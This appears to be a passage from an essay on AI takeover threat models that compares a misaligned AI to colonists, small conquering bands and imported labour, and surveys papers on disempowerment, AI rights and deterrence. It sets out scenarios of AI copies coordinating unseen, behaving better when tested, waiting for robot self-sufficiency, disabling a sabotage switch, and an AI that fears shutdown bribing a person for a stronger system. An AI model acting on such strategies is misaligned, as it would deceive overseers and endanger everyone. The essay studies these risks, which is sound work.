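| Unity | Loose | One commander, with rivals close behind | Low | Low, often because owners mixed peoples | Possibly high within one model, unknown between models |
| Home base | Overseas, beyond native reach | Overseas, but slow to help | Country of origin | Lost or far away | Data centres in human territory |
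| Who brought them | Their own government, company or church | Themselves, usually with a licence | Employers, relatives or themselves | Owners and employers | Developers and customers |

AI now has most in common with imported labour. Companies create it to do their work, own it and can get rid of it. Imported workers have occasionally taken over a colony. In French Saint-Domingue, about half a million enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one when they revolted in 1791, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. They were freeing themselves from a murderous system, so the comparison with a misaligned AI applies only to their economic position. The planters depended on them for nearly everything and could not easily replace them.

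If AI took power within the next few years, it would be closest to the small band, because it would need people to do its physical work. But it would depend on them much less for local knowledge than a small band would. Cortés could talk to the Aztecs only through interpreters, chiefly a Nahua woman known as Malintzin. A language model can already use the languages of the people around it and has been trained on their laws, news and repair manuals. It would still need people for knowledge that isn't written down, such as which valve sticks in a particular power station.

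Of the factors in the table, AI could come to match the settlers only on growth and labour, which mattered most in the colonial cases. The other factors provide the best arguments against the settler precedent.

### Living on human hardware

Settlers could replace their losses from a home country that the people they displaced could not attack. Aboriginal Australians, for example, had no way to blockade Liverpool. A misaligned AI would be based in data centres that governments could raid or disconnect, so in this respect it would start in a much weaker position than the settlers did.

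*Against Coercion* (2026) bases its case for peace on AI's dependence on people. It proposes a "synthetic social contract" under which people supply the energy, microchips and mechanical parts that AI needs, and both sides profit. An AI that started a war would risk its own survival. But the paper accepts that an advanced AI might eventually automate all physical work with robots. A misaligned AI that expected this could accept the whole argument and simply wait until then to start a war. The mamluks also depended completely on the sultan's court at first, but this restrained them less once they were guarding it.

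Another objection is that AI has no desires of its own. When the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared a conflict with AI to guns against sticks, one critic replied that colonists were competing for territory, while an AI has no hunger, has only the goals people give it, and does nothing without a prompt. That is a fair description of a chatbot, but it is less true of agents that work for hours on one instruction and choose their own intermediate steps. An AI could also use up resources without being hungry. If someone told it to make as much money as possible and it took this too literally, it would have a reason to acquire more power stations.

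### Whether AI would want the land

Unlike settler families, computers don't need farmland. If all the AI in the world draws 50 gigawatts, and a solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, then solar farms covering 5,000 square kilometres could power it, an area about a quarter the size of Wales.

But after ten doublings AI would need about 5 million square kilometres, an area equal to roughly a third of the world's cropland. It could put the panels in the Sahara, which is larger than that, or eventually in space. Native people, too, were left with land the settlers did not want, until gold was found there. Conflict is likely to start before AI needs farmland, because the quickest way for an AI to get more electricity would be to take it from the grid that people already use, and a misaligned AI might do that.

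An AI strong enough to take these things might still leave people alone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that when powerful agents have conflicting goals, they overwhelmingly end up in mutual benefit, conflict avoidance or indifference. Colonial history has good examples, such as the long French alliance with the peoples of the Great Lakes. But the claim is about agents that all have power, and the Great Lakes peoples lost their position when they no longer had enough power. Indifference also protects people only while the indifferent party has no use for what they need to live.

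*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, describes being in the newcomer's position in Factorio, a computer game about automation. The player crash-lands on a planet and has to build a rocket to get home. Machines do the work, so the planet's insect-like natives are of no use to the player, and they attack more as the factories pollute. Raemon had resolved to harm them as little as possible. But the only oil nearby was under one of their colonies, and later a small camp kept attacking an iron mine. Raemon spared both, though this took a lot of extra time, and was surprised by how tempting it was not to.

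The game is not evidence of how often such conflicts can be resolved, because its designers made the natives unable to trade, negotiate or move. It does show how a newcomer with no hatred for the locals can start to wish they were somewhere else.

### One people or many

Settlers came from different countries and churches, fought one another and sometimes rebelled against their own governments. Copies of one AI model, by contrast, start out identical. One copy can predict fairly well what another will do by considering what it would do itself, so copies might cooperate without exchanging messages that people could intercept.

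This sameness also helps people monitor the copies. Ousamequin could not have learned what 20,000 English colonists would do by studying one of them, but researchers can run thousands of tests on one copy of a model, and what they find will probably be true of the rest. The tests are less informative if the model detects them and behaves better than it otherwise would.

Copies can also diverge, and models from rival companies are trained differently from the start. But groups with different origins can unite against another group. The historian Peter Silver argues in *Our Savage Neighbors* that German, Irish and English colonists in Pennsylvania, who had distrusted one another, came to see themselves as one white people largely through fear of Indian attacks. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, with no African representatives present, fourteen rival governments agreed on rules for claiming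 African territory.

There are faint signs that AI agents could form a common identity of this kind. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) examined posts on a social network for AI agents. Some agents described safety filters as shackles and humans as rulers to overthrow, or as an obsolete kind of mind, and other agents agreed in the comments. This is weak evidence about what the agents want, because models learn to write from a lot of science fiction and people can tell their agents what to post. But it does suggest that agents can easily take up the role of "us against the humans".

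Raemon worries more about divergence than unity. Most early AIs might be kind and agree to protect the Earth, but digital minds can be copied and modified, and lineages that grab more resources will have more copies. After enough generations, these lineages could outnumber the others and ignore the agreement. Raemon guesses that most humans would die out 10 to 80 years after such a promising start, but is very uncertain.

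Pennsylvania shows that a kind founding generation may not be enough to protect the people already living in a place. William Penn, the Quaker who founded the colony in 1681, bought land from the Delawares and kept the peace with them. In 1737 his sons used a doubtful old deed to take about 1,200 square miles from the same people. In 1763 frontier settlers who despised Quaker policy murdered 20 Conestogas living under the colony's protection. This could happen without any settler's values changing, because new settlers with other values kept arriving. But Pennsylvania's government was too weak to restrain them, and Raemon allows that superintelligent AIs might foresee the problem and build something strong enough to prevent it.

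### Learning from human culture

Unlike the men who landed with Cortés, language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, including most of what people have written about the wrongs of colonialism. This may give AIs some sympathy for us, but we should not expect too much from it. Settlers displaced people who shared their basic nature, even though many settlers read every Sunday that they should love their neighbour.

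Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that human culture could also become less favourable to humans once AIs transmit it. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because prophets promised this would bring back the dead and drive out the British. About 40,000 people starved. Beliefs like that tend to die out because they ruin the people who hold them. If AIs did most of the thinking and writing, ideas that harm humans could spread without healthy humans to pass them on.

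A reader objected in the discussion of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that there are now more than 9 million Xhosa, even though most of the world's ideas can survive without Xhosa brains. Those ideas have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. The objection is good, because having no reason to keep a people alive is different from having a reason to kill them. But demand for their labour also protected the Xhosa. After the famine, about 30,000 of them took work in the Cape Colony, whose farmers wanted labourers, while the government gave much of their land to settlers. The Xhosa may not have recovered as well if nobody had wanted them as workers.

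### From small band to settlers

AI could change from one type to the other. In a scenario quoted in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, AI and robots go from producing 10 per cent of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire because their work is no longer worth much, and they keep their titles of power while AIs make the decisions. Nearly all the AIs are content to work for people at first, but then their values drift.

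In this scenario the AI becomes self-sufficient before anyone could say it had taken over. Cortés had to conquer Mexico before anyone could settle it, but an AI could let customers build its settler economy gradually, by ordering robots, and the companies involved would do this for profit. A patient misaligned AI would then have little reason to act early.

AI's dependence on people is better measured by how long the machines could keep running and replacing themselves if people stopped working for them than by the share of output the machines produce. If people did only 1 per cent of the work but that included repairing the grid, AI would still need them. AI might also stop needing people while they still did half of all work, if they did it mostly for one another.

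Virginia went through something like this test three times. Powhatan nearly ended the colony in the winter of 1609–10 by cutting off its food. In 1622 his successor Opechancanough attacked without warning and killed 347 colonists, more than a quarter of the total. The colony survived because ships kept bringing more people, and the English treated the attack as grounds for taking more land. Opechancanough attacked again in 1644 and killed some 400 to 500 colonists, but by then this was only about one in twenty. Within 35 years the colony had gone from depending on its neighbours to being able to withstand their deadliest attack.

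Some signs would show how much AI still depends on people, even though nobody will stop work across the world to find out. If AI can do mental work cheaply but repairs still need human hands, the wages of electricians and data-centre technicians should rise as AI expands. If their wages fell while the number of data centres kept growing, robots would probably be replacing them. Robots that can build other robots from raw materials, or an army or police force that can operate without human recruits, would be clearer signs that AI needs people less. The English offered their native allies less as they needed them less, so people working with a powerful AI might also notice their terms getting worse.

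Miller's argument about rivals is the main reason to think an AI might act before any of this had happened. Companies replace their leading models every few months, so a misaligned model's rivals would include its own successor as well as other companies' AIs. If it expected the next version to have different goals, waiting for a robot economy would mean leaving that economy to someone else. It could then strike early with human allies, as Cortés did, and have them build the robots afterwards. Or it could try to pass its goals on to its successor, which would let it wait. It may get the chance to do this, because AI already does a growing share of the work of developing new models.

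## What the precedent implies for humans

If AI does come to resemble the settlers, with its own workforce and a use for the land and energy that people depend on, the outcome for humans could vary widely, as it did for colonized peoples. The Beothuk of Newfoundland died out as a distinct people, and Shanawdithit, the last one the colonists knew of, died in 1829. The Cherokees lost nearly all their eastern land but rebuilt their farms and government west of the Mississippi. The Māori kept some land and had seats in parliament, but settlers' descendants became the majority in their country.

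The equivalents for humans would be extinction, dispossession and survival with reduced power. Only extinction is certain to be permanent. Because some Native people survived, their populations grew again in the twentieth century and they won back some land.

### Losing work, then everything else

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote short stories in which AI leads to the death of everyone or almost everyone. They wrote them for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask how it could happen, and present them as possibilities rather than forecasts.

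In one story, an AI that makes social media posts concludes that humans might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more capable system, and the two AIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent but less than half of people side with them and help them win a world war. The survivors live pleasantly for a while, but the AIs secretly build enough robots to run an economy without humans, then use the living world, including people, as fuel and building material.

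In this scenario, the AI first depends on human allies, as Cortés depended on native ones, then multiplies like the settlers until it no longer needs them, and finally kills all humans, including its allies. Colonial history supports the last step least. Settlers took land from native allies they no longer needed, including the Creeks who fought for Andrew Jackson, but they seldom tried to kill every survivor. Hunting down scattered people was expensive, and some settlers objected. An AI with cheap robots and no such objections would lack both restraints, so extinction is possible, but the precedent better supports dispossession.

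In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Landowners find that solar panels earn more than crops, and most people starve. This could happen without anyone intending to kill them.

The Beothuk died out in a similar way. English fishing crews and settlers occupied the coast where the Beothuk had caught salmon and seals. The Beothuk mostly avoided Europeans and traded little with them, so hardly any colonist had a reason to want them there. Some settlers killed Beothuk, but hunger and disease probably killed more of them. No government ordered their destruction, and from 1769 the colony's governors forbade killing them.

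*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever rebels. In the paper's view, economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because economies and governments need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI gets better at people's jobs, a company or army that keeps using people will lose to one that doesn't. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on the government more than it depends on them.

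Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America now, many of which produce remarkable art and reach wider audiences but remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford food because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

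*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses "peaceful human disempowerment" to describe a milder future in which humans lose much of their share of wealth and power but keep their rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a comfortable loss of control would be an enormous loss of human potential, and that it might not stay comfortable.

Rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or similar income, are the best existing evidence that governments tend to answer less to citizens they don't need. But people in these states can still live well without being needed. Qatari citizens are among the richest people in the world, although the economy depends little on their labour. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, with few rights. Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one.

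Useful work is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good life, and control of the government can matter more. However, Qatar can deport its foreign workers, while a country whose army and power grid ran on AI could not easily remove the AI.

### The price of leaving people alone

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues for negotiation partly because he expects the first AI agents with goals of their own to be unable to take over the world. An agent that wanted paperclips, for example, could buy them if it could legally earn money, whereas stealing them might get it shut down. Barnett also relies on Fearon's point that some settlement is usually better for both sides than war. He does not think that this makes AI safe, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent if AI transforms the economy this century.

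*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses an example to show why both sides in a conflict could prefer a settlement. In the example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

If the AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning instead, it can expect about 80 per cent from the same war, and would leave people at most about 20 per cent to avoid it. If it also has a weapon that kills people without damaging anything else, such as an engineered disease, it would leave them at most 0.1 per cent. People's share therefore depends much more on how destructive the war would be than on their slim chance of winning it.

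One critic of Barnett argues on these grounds that an AI would never pay people more than it would cost to remove them, and that people need a lot of land. If all eight billion people lived as densely as Bangladeshis do, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would still take up about 5 per cent of the land outside Antarctica. Farms take up much more, covering 44 per cent of habitable land.

Barnett has suggested that people might do well with a tiny share of all resources, such as 0.01 per cent, though this was not his best guess. That share could be plenty once AI had spread to other planets. But 0.01 per cent of the land outside Antarctica is an area about the size of Montenegro. A settlement with AI would have to get people through the early years, when an AI has little beyond the Earth and loses most from delays to its growth.

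*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that is 99.9 per cent sure of winning a fight with humans and offers them 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe. *Agenda* treats such a deal as the result of a catastrophic failure, but better than a fight that people would almost certainly lose. The deal also faces the commitment problem, because the AI would have to keep its word as it grew stronger. *Will AI and humanity go to war* argues that this problem is especially likely between humans and AI. It says the same of mistakes about the other side's strength, because people have trouble measuring what an AI can do.

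Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, objected that wherever the law draws the line, an AI that wants to cross it will look for sneaky ways to do so. Barnett answered that humans have different values too, but mostly live in peace because laws make cooperation worthwhile. Byrnes thinks this works among humans only because nearly all of us badly want to fit in, and so rarely look for clever crimes to commit. He added that some settlements that prevent conflict are extortion. An AI that would profit from a pandemic might accept money not to start one, then soon demand far more. And if AIs don't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe us out and share our property.

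Another argument for peace is that every AI will eventually become obsolete, so AIs should want laws that protect the property of those who can no longer defend it. Colonial law shows how the strong can limit that protection to themselves. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court ruled that native nations could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. The ruling made settlers' own titles more secure. AIs could likewise respect one another's property without respecting ours.

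### Trade without security

Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own taxes would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300, although the accountant takes twice as long. An AI might hire people for the same reason, even if it were better than them at everything.

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that shows how this could work between people and AIs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* describes the tool and asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. Krier has said he doesn't think comparative advantage alone would be enough to make AI go well.

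Comparative advantage means that trading is better than having no dealings, but the weaker side may still earn too little to live on, and the stronger side may do better by taking what it wants. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The animals could still pull a plough, but for most farmers the work was no longer worth the feed and pasture.

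*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He argued that comparative advantage never implied that Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

Colonists and Native Americans traded furs, deerskins, cloth, guns and food for generations, and colonists also bought a good deal of land from them. Some people have wrongly claimed that the two groups hardly traded.

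But trade did not make native land secure, and sometimes it helped colonists get that land. A native hunter could gain from every sale while his nation's position got worse. By 1773 Creeks and Cherokees owed so much to deerskin traders that their leaders gave up more than 2 million acres in Georgia to cancel the debts.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the outcome depends on which resource AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could pay people in food to do work that would otherwise use chips, since people don't consume chips themselves. If it were short of energy, feeding people would use energy it needed, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would solve this by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again. But such an AI could presumably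 build more chips too, so energy could become scarce again. Because people have to eat every day, one long energy shortage could kill most of us even if there were plenty of energy afterwards.

They also use a model to argue that trade can earn more than war. A successful surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000 points and ends the game, while each round of trade earns each side 3, so trade has earned more after 1,667 rounds. The model leaves out any later gains from what the winner captures. If captured land and power stations earned the AI 4 points a round, trade would never catch up.

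Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme fails once human labour is worth nothing to AI. They cite research from India, where cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. This is decent evidence that trade helps groups live together, but neither group had found a cheap replacement for the other.

### Rival AIs

Rivalry between AIs could protect people if, as Thompson suggests, they could flee from one AI to another. Native peoples around the Great Lakes benefited from the rivalry between France and Britain. But rival powers can also settle their differences at a weaker people's expense. In 1783 Britain ceded the land between the Appalachians and the Mississippi to the United States without consulting the native nations who lived there, some of whom had just fought for Britain. In 1900 Russia and Japan, which went to war with each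 other four years later, joined six other countries in sending an army to Beijing to put down the Boxer uprising against foreigners.

Siam, now Thailand, is a better example for the optimists. Britain held Burma to its west and France held Indochina to its east. In 1896 they agreed to leave Siam's central region alone, because each preferred an independent buffer to a Siam that the other controlled. A weaker country can therefore benefit from rivalry even when neither rival needs its workers. AIs that distrusted one another might leave some land and power stations in human hands for the same reason. But even with its own government and skilled diplomats, Siam had to give up much of the territory it had claimed.

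Rivals can also do great harm to people they are not trying to remove. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict that harms humans might not harm the AIs. In 1779, during the American Revolution, George Washington sent an army against the Haudenosaunee nations that had sided with Britain. It burned about 40 of their towns and the crops around them. The war was about who would govern the colonies, but many Haudenosaunee lost their homes and spent the next winter hungry.

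### Keeping something AI needs

If people can get better terms when a war would bring heavier losses, they could try to make those losses heavier. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", named after a Soviet system meant to launch nuclear missiles even if the country's leaders were dead. Theirs would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. People would lose less than the AI would, because most everyday computing runs on other chips. Salib and Goldstein also argue that even an off switch that might fail would be useful, because it would make an attack riskier.

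An AI could rebuild sabotaged chip factories, so the threat of sabotage would deter a patient AI less. Suppose that sabotage set the AI back by three years, and that it valued each year's gains 2 per cent less than those of the year before. The delay would reduce the value of everything it expected to gain by about 6 per cent. With a yearly discount of 5 per cent, the reduction would be about 14 per cent. The threat would not deter an AI that could disable the sabotage system first, and a false alarm could also trigger the sabotage.

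A threat to withhold supplies requires people to act together. Powhatan nearly destroyed Jamestown by cutting off its food, but he could not control everyone who had corn to sell. In 1610 the Patawomecks, at the edge of his territory, sold the English a shipload. An AI that needed electricity or repairs could get them the same way if even a few countries or companies would trade with it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose gentler ways to stay in control, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing what AI earns and restricting the assets it can own. They admit that each would mean forgoing some of the wealth AI could produce. A country that adopted these limits on its own could fall behind others, so they expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps and to need international agreement.

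### Rights while they still count

Salib and Goldstein, like Barnett, would give AIs the right to own property and make contracts. Kulveit and colleagues might restrict those rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with no rights has nothing to lose by breaking the law, while courts could fine an AI that owned property. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, since the AI population could quickly outgrow ours, and they would require AIs to report their computing use to regulators. They want AIs to have property and contract rights by the time AI first becomes strong enough to be a serious threat.

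In this proposal the people already living in a place give legal rights to the newcomers, which has colonial precedents. The kingdom of Hawaii let foreigners buy land from 1850. By the 1890s foreigners and their companies owned most of the private land and had brought in tens of thousands of workers from Asia to grow sugar. In 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the queen while US marines stood by.

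Mexico tried attaching conditions to settlers' rights. In the 1820s it gave land in Texas to American settlers who promised to obey its laws and become Catholics. In 1830 it banned further immigration from the United States, much as Salib and Goldstein would limit copying. The settlers kept coming, and in 1836 they declared independence. This shows that conditions do little to protect a government that cannot enforce them. It does not show that conditional rights must fail, because Mexico was much weaker than the United States. Still, secret copies of an AI may be harder to count than settlers.

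People's own rights will also need someone willing to enforce them. Māori treaty rights regained some force in the late twentieth century because New Zealand's parliament and courts chose to honour them, but nobody enforced the Cherokees' victory in the Supreme Court. Owning capital may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. It would be safer for people to keep control of the courts, the police and the army, and to settle how before AI can do the work of these institutions.

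### AI that cares about people

If AI cared about people, it would have a reason to protect us even when we had nothing to offer it or threaten it with. Byrnes's reply to Barnett implies that whether AI cares about us matters more than the choice of legal rules. Even a little care might be enough, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had spread through the solar system could leave us our share while giving up very little, but one that didn't care about us at all would have no reason to give up even that.

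Sceptics reply that nobody knows how to specify care for humans precisely enough, or how to make sure training produces it. Some observers are more hopeful, because language models already show more empathy than these observers expected. But a model's behaviour while people can still switch it off is only weak evidence of how it would treat them once they no longer can.

People who mean well can also do serious harm. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal people of mainland Tasmania to leave, believing he was saving them from the settlers. The government sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where officials fed them, dressed them in European clothes and taught them Christianity, but they wanted to go home. By 1847 only 47 were left.
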